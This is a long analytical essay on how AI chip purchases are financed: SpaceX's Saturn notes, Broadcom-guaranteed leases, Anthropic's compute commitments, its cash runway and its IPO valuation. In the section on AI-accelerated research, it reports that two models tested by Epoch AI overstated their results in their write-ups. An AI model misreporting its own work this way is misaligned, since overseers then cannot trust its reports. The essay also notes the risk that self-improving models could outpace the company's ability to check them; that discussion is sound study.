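Moody's rated Saturn's class A notes one notch above SpaceX, although it stressed that the notes depend on a single debtor. udn's *SpaceX發債320億美元買輝達晶片 銀行先設防* attributes the ratings partly to the strict payment terms. SpaceX's own Baa1 rating had already attracted doubts. Advisor Perspectives (2026) pointed out that Moody's gave it despite "sustained negative free cash flow", whereas Nvidia had little debt and more than $1 billion of free cash flow when it received the same rating almost a decade ago.

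Investors in a lease can face less risk than the company's ordinary bondholders if the company would keep paying rent during bankruptcy. In a US bankruptcy, a company that wants to keep leased equipment generally has to catch up on missed rent and continue to pay in full, while those bondholders wait. By this argument, SpaceX would keep paying for its leased chips because it could not run its AI business without them.

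SpaceX's own figures support this. The company says its AI investments pay for themselves in less than a year, according to NDTV Profit's *SpaceX Agrees To $40 Billion Chip-Financing Deal With Apollo*. Rent would start at about $11 billion a year once all the Saturn equipment is in place. The chips could cover that even if they earned only a quarter of what a one-year payback implies, in which case a bankrupt SpaceX would be better off keeping them.

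But SpaceX made that claim during a shortage of computing, and if it went bankrupt, the most likely reason would be the failure of its AI business. CNA's *SpaceX gets investment-grade ratings with stable outlook from top agencies* reports that S&P considers its space and connectivity businesses strong and its AI business uncertain. SpaceX could launch rockets and sell satellite internet without these chips. If market rents had fallen below what it was paying, it could threaten to return the chips unless investors accepted less. A court might also decide that a lease that repays nearly the full cost of the equipment is really a loan. SpaceX could then try to keep the chips, repay only what they were worth, and treat the rest of the debt as unsecured.

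Aircraft finance can test the argument because rating agencies have long considered how badly an airline needs the planes that secure its debt. When the pandemic cut passenger demand by more than 90%, Moody's (2020) reviewed 50 series of aircraft-backed certificates and downgraded at least one class in 41 of them. It expected aircraft values to fall by at least 10%, and some by 35% or more. These downgrades were not defaults. But an airline cannot fly without planes, and US law gives aircraft lenders a special right, which chip lenders lack, to repossess their collateral quickly from a bankrupt borrower.

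Repossessing the chips could also be difficult in practice. They will be in data centres that SpaceX mostly owns and operates, so creditors could not take over a working business as easily as CoreWeave's secured lenders could. Lenders also tried to stop SpaceX from sending the chips into space, where Musk plans to build data centres. SpaceX says it will use them on Earth, but it is unclear whether the final documents require this, according to UA.News' *SpaceX creditors sought ban on launching pledged chips into space*. Thomas recalls in *SpaceX Wants AI Data Centers in Space* that after the satellite company Iridium went bankrupt, its $5 billion network sold for $25 million.

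Investors in Saturn were more cautious than the rating agencies. The largest class yielded 3.45 percentage points more than US Treasuries, at a time when the average investment-grade spread was less than one point. Davis Hebert of the research firm CreditSights said that investors wanted a high yield because SpaceX's earlier bonds had lost them money, and the structure was also unfamiliar. The extra notch in the rating is defensible because SpaceX repays principal quickly and the notes have collateral. The argument about bankruptcy adds little support, because SpaceX would be most willing to keep paying when computing was scarce, which is also when creditors could easily rent or sell the chips to someone else.

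### When the chip maker gives the guarantee

In June 2026 a special-purpose vehicle raised about $35 billion to buy TPUs, which Google develops with the chip company Broadcom, and lease them to Anthropic. This was the first time investors had financed chips for Anthropic this way. Anthropic was unprofitable and had never sold a corporate bond. Broadcom guaranteed the senior debt. Atlas SP Partners, part of Apollo, put in $800 million of equity and owns the vehicle, according to 董 in *标杆“芯片融资”交易*.

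Broadcom has to pay only if Anthropic stops paying its rent and the chips then sell for less than the remaining senior debt. If the vehicle still owed $20 billion of senior debt and the chips sold for $12 billion, Broadcom would pay $8 billion, and the junior noteholders and Atlas would get nothing from the sale. The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 bln Anthropic chip deal* describes Broadcom as covering interest payments, but other reports agree that it covers the shortfall on the debt.

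Broadcom's guarantee made the senior debt much cheaper. The vehicle sold $6 billion of senior notes to banks at one percentage point above Treasuries and $24 billion to other investors at 5.75%. The $4.5 billion of junior notes, which Broadcom does not guarantee, pay 8.5%. Some of that difference is because the junior notes are repaid after the senior notes, but their buyers are also relying on Anthropic rather than Broadcom for repayment.

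The guarantee costs Broadcom little cash at first, but Broadcom would have to pay if Anthropic got into trouble, when demand for Broadcom's new chips would probably also be weak. Broadcom's exposure falls to zero over five years as Anthropic's rent repays the notes, according to 张 in *以担保换订单！博通敲定Anthropic 350亿美元芯片大单，“AI闭环”越滚越多？*. S&P judged the guarantee mildly negative for Broadcom's credit. One holder of Broadcom's bonds said the biggest question was how the company would account for the guarantee.

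Broadcom soon agreed to support a larger deal. Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026) reported that Blackstone and three banks arranged $63 billion in October to buy more Broadcom equipment for Anthropic, including about $43.5 billion of senior debt with Broadcom's support. Broadcom has put its maximum exposure on the June deal at $29 billion. If its new guarantee covers all the senior debt, its exposure on both deals could reach $72.5 billion, compared with the $65 billion of its own debt in May. The actual peak should be lower because Anthropic will start repaying the first deal before it has drawn all of the second. Moody's warned that the risk would grow if Broadcom made several such deals in a short time.

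### Matched debt and hidden debt

Supporters argue that these vehicles match debt to the life of the assets. Alphabet's 40-year bonds will last much longer than the chips it is buying, whereas SpaceX is due to repay its chip notes in less than four years. Hyperion's bonds run until 2049, but its buildings could last that long. The match is closer in Saturn than in Hyperion, because SpaceX has promised to pay for as long as the debt lasts, while Meta has promised only four years of rent.

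The vehicles also borrow from insurers and pension funds that would not lend to a developer directly, because a lease or a guarantee can make an AI project's debt high-grade. Athene, an insurer that Apollo owns, bought some of the guaranteed notes for Anthropic's chips. But an investor whose limits count Beignet and Meta as separate borrowers could end up with far more exposure to Meta than it intended.

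Critics say the vehicles hide leverage. At the end of March 2026, Meta had $58.75 billion of notes on its balance sheet, and its *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026) listed $182.88 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Adding the full Hyperion guarantee to the notes would raise the total by nearly half. That would overstate the debt, since Meta may never have to pay, but counting the guarantee as zero assumes that Meta will stay at the campus or that the campus will keep its value.

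Meta discloses its obligations in its footnotes, so "hidden" is too strong a word for them. The word fits Saturn even less, because SpaceX's liability should appear on its balance sheet in 2027 whether or not AI succeeds. The criticism is stronger for Hyperion because of when the liability would appear. Meta would be most likely to leave if it needed less computing, and other companies would probably need less then too. The campus would therefore sell for less, and Meta would have to record a large liability just as its investors were losing confidence in AI.

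## Anthropic's long-term contracts for computing

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rents computing from cloud giants, neoclouds and the companies that own the chips it leases. By November 2026 it had committed to pay $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, according to the amended prospectus described in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). That is 11 times its annualised October revenue of $81 billion. OpenAI has less revenue and has promised to spend more by 2030, but Anthropic's commitments run until 2045.

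About half the total falls due by the end of 2030, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*.

| Period | Committed payments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7bn | $70.7bn |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9bn | $117bn |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3bn | $30bn |

In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent about $9.8 billion on computing, a rate of $39 billion a year. From late 2027, the contracts it has already signed will cost an average of three times that annual rate, whether or not it has found more customers.

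### Who Anthropic owes

Most of the amounts below come from the final prospectus of 18 November, as summarised in *Anthropic IPO* (Bercea, 2026). The exit terms come from *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). SpaceXAI is SpaceX's AI subsidiary, and Nscale and Lambda are neoclouds.

| Partner | Amount | Ends | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
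| Broadcom | $161.2bn plus interest | Five-year leases, some starting in 2027 | Only after a default |
| Google | At least $121.3bn | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5bn | 2029 | At 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110bn | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $47.2bn | June 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
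| Nscale | Up to $44.6bn | 2033 | After a serious breach or missed delivery or reliability targets |
| Lambda | $41.3bn | 2034 | As with Nscale, and $34.9bn can lapse if Lambda fails to secure a building |
| Others | About $255bn | Up to 2045 | Not itemised |

The last row shows what remains of the $900.9 billion, assuming the total includes all of SpaceXAI's fees. All the named contracts end by 2036, so the payments after that year must belong to other agreements. Many of these are probably building leases, because Anthropic has begun to install its own chips in rented data centres.

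The contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are take-or-pay and come to at least $278.5 billion. Anthropic told investors in a draft quoted in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* that "if our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." Mint's *Explained* describes the same arrangement with Amazon, where the minimum is $110 billion by April 2036. If Anthropic used only $80 billion of Amazon's services by then, it would owe the other $30 billion and get nothing for it. The minimum applies to the whole ten years, so Anthropic could perhaps buy less in a bad year and catch up later, unless the contract also sets yearly minimums.

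Broadcom's leases are for TPU systems. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes how outside investors finance these systems with a supplier's backing. Anthropic can cover some of its lease payments by issuing up to $42 billion of convertible notes to Broadcom, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). The notes normally pay 9% interest. If Anthropic misses revenue conditions in the agreement, which is when it is most likely to need the money, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. $42 billion of notes would then convert into shares worth about $49 billion.

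SpaceXAI's contracts are much easier to leave. They began in May 2026 at $1.25 billion a month, and either side could cancel, according to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026). After several additions, Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI delivered all the capacity in December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). SpaceX cannot cancel its own leases on the Saturn chips.

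### Why the published totals differ

Press reports have given totals from $518 billion to $901 billion for these commitments. The totals differ mostly because they include different contracts, but also because Anthropic signed more during the autumn.

Reuters published the $518 billion figure on 29 September, based on a confidential draft. It covers six partners: Broadcom at $161.2 billion, Google at $111.1 billion, Amazon at $110 billion, SpaceXAI at $84.5 billion, Microsoft at $31.4 billion and the chip maker AMD at about $20 billion. Reuters reported that Anthropic had to pay about 80% of the total whether or not it used the computing. Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft together account for about the same share.

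The $807 billion is a tally of the contracts in the public filing of 26 October, which Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, attribute to The New York Times. Five changes explain the increase:

| Change from the $518bn total | Amount |
|---|---|
| TPU capacity for delivery from 2028 to 2031 | up to $150bn |
| Nscale and Lambda | $85.9bn |
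| More computing from SpaceXAI | $36.0bn |
| More computing from Microsoft | $13.5bn |
| More computing from Google | $3.4bn |

The TPU capacity has no fixed price, so $807 billion overstates what Anthropic had definitely promised those partners. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cautions against treating the figure as a measure of fixed liabilities.

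Anthropic published its own total, $895.4 billion, on 2 November and raised it to $900.9 billion eight days later. Both figures exclude another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic may pay under agreements without fixed dollar commitments, according to National Law Review (2026) and Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Those agreements probably include the ones for the later TPUs and AMD's chips. If so, Anthropic's total includes over $250 billion that is missing from the $807 billion tally, because the other contracts in the tally come to only about $637 billion.

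The prospectus also has a table of contractual obligations that adds up to $320 billion, little more than a third of what Anthropic expects to pay. The table probably omits leases that have not begun and contracts signed after September.

### A fixed bill and uncertain revenue

Anthropic linked its recent growth in revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months earlier. The company starts paying when the capacity becomes available, and the cost then hardly depends on how much of it customers use.

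Usage fees made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Five customers accounted for about a quarter of that revenue, and many customers can cut their spending at any time. To calculate annualised revenue, Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and monthly subscriptions by 12. The $81 billion is therefore what Anthropic would earn in a year if customers kept using Claude as much as they did in October, which most have not promised to do.

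Revenue per dollar spent on compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. It then fell to about $1.72 in the third quarter, as compute spending rose from 48% to 58% of revenue.

To break even, Anthropic needs about $1.82 of revenue for each dollar it spends on computing. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, so costs other than computing were about 45% of revenue. That leaves 55 cents of each dollar of revenue to pay for computing, and 1 divided by 0.55 is 1.82. Anthropic was above this ratio in the second quarter, when it made an operating profit of $974 million.

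### How long the cash would last

A simple model shows how much depends on the timing of growth. If R is a year's revenue and C is the year's bill for computing, then:

Change in cash = 0.55R − C

The model starts in October 2026 with annualised revenue of $81 billion and $132 billion of cash. The cash figure is from the end of June, but Anthropic's operating loss since then was small. Its $146.6 billion of liquidity in September included bank credit lines, which it would have to repay. C is $70.7 billion in the first year and $117 billion a year after that. Revenue either triples steadily over one or two years and then levels off, or does not grow at all.

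| Year to September | Triples in one year | Triples in two years | Stays flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027: revenue | $148bn | $108bn | $81bn |
| 2027: cash at end | $142bn | $121bn | $106bn |
| 2028: revenue | $243bn | $187bn | $81bn |
| 2028: cash at end | $159bn | $106bn | $33bn |
| 2029: revenue | $243bn | $243bn | $81bn |
| 2029: cash at end | $175bn | $123bn | None left after March 2029 |

If revenue triples in two years instead of one, Anthropic loses money for two years but never comes close to running out of cash. If revenue stays flat, the company runs out in about two and a half years. The roughly $105 billion, before fees, that it raised in its November listing and a private sale of shares to suppliers would postpone that to late summer 2030.

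The model overstates the cash spent on other costs, because some of them are share awards, which use no cash. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, cites Bloomberg's adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter, which suggests that such items were about 14% of revenue. If the model excluded them, the cash in the flat case without the listing would last about five months longer.

How the $900.9 billion treats SpaceXAI could matter more. If it leaves out fees that Anthropic can avoid by cancelling, keeping SpaceXAI's chips would cost up to an extra $37 billion a year. Anthropic could avoid the fees from about May 2027, so the extra cost would reach about $90 billion by September 2029. If revenue took two years to triple, Anthropic would then have about $33 billion of cash instead of $123 billion. The model also leaves out new contracts, which Anthropic will need if it keeps growing.

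Tripling in one year would be a slowdown for Anthropic, because its revenue grew 47% between the second and third quarters, a pace that would multiply it by 4.6 over a year. Tripling in two years, which gives about $210 billion in the model, is closer to the company's own forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, reported in Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026). The article's author, who works with large companies on AI, thinks the forecast is realistic but doubts that customers will adopt AI as fast as the computing capacity arrives.

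Revenue could also stop growing, or even fall. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's coding tools is nearly saturated. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) reports that Meta and Microsoft, both large customers, have been steering their staff towards in-house alternatives, and that other companies have capped their engineers' spending on AI. OpenAI's annualised revenue hardly changed between September and November. If Anthropic lost its five largest customers and replaced none of them, it would have about $11 billion a year less to spend on computing.

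Anthropic can survive a year's delay in its growth because it has not bought enough computing to keep growing at its fastest rate. Its third-quarter revenue was 12 times that of a year earlier. If it had expected another tenfold rise, to $810 billion a year by late 2027, and had bought a dollar of computing for every $2.08 of that revenue, the computing would cost about $389 billion a year. If revenue then only tripled, to $243 billion, Anthropic would have $134 billion a year to pay for it, about $255 billion too little. All its cash, including the money from the listing, would last about 11 months, so Anthropic would be bankrupt before the tenfold growth arrived, even if it came only a year late.

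### What Anthropic could save

If revenue stayed flat, Anthropic would be short by about $73 billion a year from October 2027. It could respond in several ways.

| Response | Saving per year | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel SpaceXAI's contracts | $37bn | 90 days' notice |
| Sublet a quarter of the remaining computing | $10bn at half price, $20bn at full price | Suppliers' permission and a tenant |
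| Postpone a quarter of payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft | $9bn | Their agreement, and payment later |

Cancelling its contracts with SpaceXAI is the only one of these savings that Anthropic can make without anyone's consent. The initial periods end in January and March 2027, so the payments could stop between April and June. If Anthropic waited until October 2027, it would still save perhaps $75 billion before the contracts expired, and its cash would last about a year longer. This estimate assumes that the committed total includes SpaceXAI's fees. If it does not, the flat case already leaves them out, and cancelling would add no savings to it.

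How much Anthropic could earn by subletting would depend on why its revenue had stalled. If its customers had moved to OpenAI, OpenAI would need more computing and might rent some of Anthropic's. If demand for AI had weakened everywhere, few companies would want it. Much of the capacity Anthropic rents is on TPUs. Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA said that TPUs are riskier to lease to a new user than Nvidia's chips, because fewer customers can use them.

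Suppliers would have reasons to accept later payments. Amazon was due to hold 14.6% of Anthropic's capital stock after the listing, and Google and Microsoft also own shares, so all three would lose an investment and a customer if Anthropic failed. But they sell rival AI products, and might prefer to take back the capacity if they could use it themselves. Together, the three responses would still leave Anthropic short by $7 billion to $17 billion a year. Broadcom's notes could cover that shortfall for a few years, at 13% interest if Anthropic had missed the revenue conditions.

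### The risk of buying too little

Revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 to $2.08 partly because Anthropic's newer models do more work with the same chips, and partly because demand grew faster than the capacity Anthropic had ordered a year or more before. When a company cannot get more chips, each extra sale raises the ratio until the company has to turn customers away.

Anthropic reached that point in the spring of 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that paying customers ran into usage limits and outages, and Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reports that the downtime pushed some business clients to competitors. Anthropic disclosed in a draft, described in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026), that its main cloud partners had also begun to see it as a competitor and would not supply all the capacity it needed.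 Anthropic filled the gap with short-term computing, which usually costs more per unit. This helps explain why the ratio fell in the third quarter.

Anthropic's accounts show why it would rather have too much capacity than too little. In the first half of 2026 it spent about $2.4 billion serving customers who paid it $16.3 billion. After partner fees and marketing, it kept roughly $4.50 for each dollar spent on serving them. If a dollar of capacity goes unused, Anthropic loses only that dollar. If p is the chance that customers will need another dollar of capacity, buying it is worthwhile when 4.5p > 1 − p, that is, when p is above about 18%.

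That calculation works only for small purchases. A company can absorb many small losses, but a very large one can bankrupt it before demand catches up. The $4.50 is also an average from a period of shortage, and it would fall if competitors forced prices down. Most of Anthropic's computing goes to research and internal use rather than paying customers, so the return on that computing depends on how well future models sell.

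Anthropic can cancel its contracts with SpaceXAI, and that right may be worth paying extra for because it protects Anthropic from part of this risk. But SpaceX can also end the contracts at 90 days' notice, and it trains its own models at some of the same sites. If computing became scarcer, Anthropic could lose that capacity when its customers needed it most.

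## Anthropic's share sale: what investors were told and what they paid

Anthropic's revenue does not yet cover the computing it has ordered for the next few years, so it also needs money from shareholders. On 18 November 2026 it priced its first public share sale, the largest listing on record, at $83 a share. Buyers had to judge how much Anthropic could earn from AI that nobody has built yet, whereas a lender only has to judge whether the company can repay a fixed sum.

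### What Anthropic told investors

According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*, Anthropic's prospectus described a future "Powerful AI" that "can exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains", work for weeks with little human help, and control robots and laboratory equipment. This is more demanding than the usual definition of AGI, which only requires matching people at most intellectual work. The company expects AI to change every sector of the economy more than electricity or industrialisation did.

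Anthropic hopes to get there partly by "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The blogger thezvi, who read the filing closely, considers this the core of the business plan. By his reading, Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to close the loop.

The company supported this plan with figures about its own work. In September 2026 Claude wrote more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and each engineer was adding more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. In April the value of Anthropic's internal Claude use overtook its monthly payroll, excluding share awards. These figures measure how much Anthropic uses Claude, not how much it gains from it. The extra code may add little,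 and Anthropic values its own usage at customers' prices, which are far above its costs.

Anthropic also estimated that knowledge workers did more than $40 trillion of work in 2025, about a third of world output, which Mint puts at $118 trillion. Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity* cautions that such a figure is not a sales forecast. Anthropic's annualised revenue in October was 0.2% of the $40 trillion. The figure is also a poor guide to what a developer can charge, because customers adopt AI largely to save money. If a law firm replaces $100,000 of work with $5,000 of AI, the developer's market is $5,000.

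Risk factors fill 93 pages of Anthropic's IPO filing, nearly a third of the document (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", of flaws that one model could pass on to the next, and of new models arriving too quickly for it to test them properly. It doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. It also told investors that its growth rate "may not be sustainable" (Kahawatungu, *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*) and that its growth so far might reflect an early phase of adoption that could slow or stop (newmoney, *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*).

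Companies routinely publish long lists of risks, partly because warnings make it harder for shareholders to sue, so Anthropic's list is weak evidence of what its managers expect. But the most serious risks on the list would arise if the business plan succeeded. If Anthropic's models learn to develop better models themselves, they could improve faster than the company can check them.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

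Investors received the best outside evidence two weeks before the sale from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, which implies that the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

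Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. The tasks have clear answers, so progress on messier work could be slower. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up.

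Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If he is right, Anthropic knows something valuable that its rivals do not, but buyers of the shares had to take that on trust.

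In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. The policy counts either observed or expected acceleration, and Anthropic based its decision on expectations, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. Investors have reason to care whether the acceleration was observed or expected, because an expected speed-up is a forecast from a company that was selling shares.

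Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) gave investors a reason for doubt. In October, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method that matched a recent human-designed one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups overstated these results. Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task, and they had already been exposed to the human method.

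The two studies are compatible, because Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant, whereas Epoch AI tested whether a model could come up with a new method by itself. METR also had data on newer, unreleased models. Investors therefore had fairly good evidence that AI speeds up research when people direct it, and much less evidence that AI could soon do the research alone. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

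Even a confirmed doubling would not determine what the shares are worth, because METR studied only Anthropic. If OpenAI and Google are speeding up as much, powerful AI will arrive sooner, but Anthropic will not have a larger lead or be able to charge more for it.

### From $2 trillion to $83 a share

Private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. By late September the listing was expected to value it at more than $2 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). Saini and Wang's *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* reports that in October some investors cut their estimates of its value from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after Anthropic disclosed some of its finances at an investor event. Share prices were falling around the world at the time, so Anthropic's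 figures may explain only part of the cut.

In November Anthropic proposed a price range of $70 to $78 a share, which Bercea says would value the company at $1.26 trillion to $1.41 trillion with all shares counted. It then priced the shares at $83 and increased the number on offer from 825 million to 980 million. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97, 17% above the sale price.

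Anthropic's total value depends on which shares one counts. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026) reports 13.20 billion shares outstanding after the sale. Employees also hold options to buy 1.77 billion shares at an average of $2.91 each, and 1.07 billion share awards that they have not fully earned. Anthropic has reserved another 2.05 billion shares for future grants. The table applies these final counts to each price. Its middle column assumes that Anthropic buys back shares with the money employees pay to exercise their options.

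| Price | Shares outstanding | With options and awards already granted | Fully diluted, including shares reserved for later grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70, bottom of the range | $0.92tn | $1.12tn | $1.27tn |
| $78, top of the range | $1.03tn | $1.25tn | $1.41tn |
| $83, sale price | $1.10tn | $1.33tn | $1.50tn |
| $111.50, first trade | $1.47tn | $1.78tn | $2.02tn |
| $97, first close | $1.28tn | $1.55tn | $1.75tn |

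Most headlines used the last column. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) put the company at around $2 trillion, which matches its value at the opening price with every possible share included. The middle column is the best measure of the price buyers put on the whole company, because it includes existing options and awards, which are real claims on the company, but excludes the reserved shares, which Anthropic will issue only in return for future work. The price per share doesn't depend on which shares are counted. At $83, it was 41% above the $58.90 that investors had paid in May, after adjusting for a share split.

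Investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. Those orders probably exaggerate the demand, because an investor who expects to receive a seventh of its order has reason to ask for seven times what it wants. The first-day rise in the share price is better evidence that the $83 offer price was low. At that day's closing price, the shares Anthropic sold to the public would have raised $13.4 billion more.

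Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares at $83, generally without voting rights. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) lists Google and Nvidia at $10 billion each, AMD at $2.5 billion, Microsoft, Broadcom and the memory maker Micron at $1 billion each, and the chipmaker TSMC at $500 million. Google's and AMD's purchases counted towards earlier commitments, so nearly half of this money had already been committed. Most of the seven can also expect to sell Anthropic chips or computing, so the $81.3 billion from the public offering is better evidence of investors' confidence in the shares.

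### What the price could mean

One way to value the company is to imagine several futures, estimate what it would be worth in each, and weight the results by their probabilities. If *p* is the probability of a future, *W* is the company's value at a date *t* years away, and *r* is the discount rate, then:

Value today = the sum of *p* × *W* / (1 + *r*)ᵗ over all the futures

The discount rate is the yearly return that investors require for waiting and for taking risk. The probabilities already account for the chance that AGI does not arrive, so the only risk the rate has to cover is uncertainty about how Anthropic would do in each future. The numbers below are illustrative and chosen to add up to the sale price.

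| Future | Probability | Value at that date | Discount rate | Value today | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early AGI, in late 2029 | 20% | $5tn | 15% | $3.29tn | $0.66tn |
| Late AGI, in late 2034 | 40% | $4tn | 15% | $1.31tn | $0.52tn |
| No AGI by 2034 | 40% | $0.5tn in 2029 | 10% | $0.38tn | $0.15tn |
| Total | 100% | | | | $1.33tn, or $83 a share |

A value of $5 trillion is 25 times a yearly profit of $200 billion. To earn that profit at a 30% margin, Anthropic would need revenue of $667 billion, about eight times October's annualised figure. The late case has a lower value because rivals would have had five more years to catch up. Without AGI, Anthropic would be a large software company with, for example, $150 billion of revenue and $30 billion of profit.

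Changing one assumption at a time shows how little the price reveals about investors' beliefs.

| Change | Value per share |
|---|---|
| Early AGI half as likely (no AGI more likely instead), but worth $10tn to Anthropic | $86 |
| AGI certain by late 2029, but Anthropic worth only $2tn | $82 |
| Anthropic worth $1.25tn in 2029 without AGI | $97 |
| Discount rate of 12% in both AGI cases | $94 |
| AGI three years later in both AGI cases | $58 |

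An investor who is certain that AGI will arrive by 2029, but expects competition to keep profits down, would pay almost the same as one who gives early AGI a 20% chance. The price therefore can't be used to distinguish confidence in the technology from confidence that Anthropic will be able to charge for it. An investor could also justify the price without much faith in AGI. If Anthropic could reach $200 billion of revenue by 2029 with tools like today's and keep a quarter of it as profit, the business could be worth $1.25 trillion then, which alone would justify about $59 a share today.

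The same model helps to interpret analysts' valuations. The research firm Morningstar valued the shares at $92, which an investor could reach by lowering the discount rate in the AGI cases from 15% to about 12.5%. Melius Research set a target of $155. Price targets are usually forecasts for a year ahead, so at a required return of 15% this one is worth about $135 today. To reach $135, an investor would have to change the assumptions much more, such as by raising the chance of early AGI from 20% to 50% and cutting the chance of no AGI to 15%, or by keeping the original probabilities and assuming that Anthropic would be worth 70% more in both AGI cases. An investor could therefore accept both Melius's target and Morningstar's view of when AGI will arrive if they also expected Anthropic to earn much more from it.

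A three-year delay reduces the value by 30%, to roughly what investors paid in May, even though Anthropic eventually earns just as much. The loss would probably be larger, because Anthropic has to pay for most of its computing regardless of its revenue. If revenue stayed flat, Anthropic would be short by $73 billion a year from late 2027. A shortfall of that size throughout the three-year delay would total $219 billion. Weighted by the 60% chance of the two AGI cases, that would reduce the value by up to another $8 a share.

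### When a share stops being worth anything

The model leaves out the catastrophes described in Anthropic's prospectus. If there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, the expected value of every asset falls by 10%, because government bonds, cash and houses would become worthless along with Anthropic's shares. Nobody therefore gains by selling Anthropic to buy something else. thezvi makes this point about Anthropic's own shares and bonds, which would do equally badly. A high share price is therefore no evidence that investors think extinction is unlikely. If they worried about extinction, they might save less, but that would affect interest rates more than the price of one company's shares relative to others.

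Shareholders could also lose everything while the rest of the economy survives. A government might take over the company, or a court might award damages larger than its assets. Investors can avoid these risks by owning something else, so they should pay less for the shares. A 10% chance of such a loss in the AGI cases would cut the value in the model from $83 to about $76. The probability is hard to estimate because no company has caused harm on that scale with AI and no government has seized one for having built AGI.

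Shareholders also can't easily know how much money would be worth to them after AGI. If AI made most people rich, an extra dollar would matter less to them, so they should pay less today for shares that pay off in that future. But an office worker who might lose her job to AI could accept a low return on Anthropic's shares, because they would pay most when she had lost her salary and needed the money more. Investors in these two situations could choose different discount rates even if they agreed on every forecast.

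### The price of slowing down

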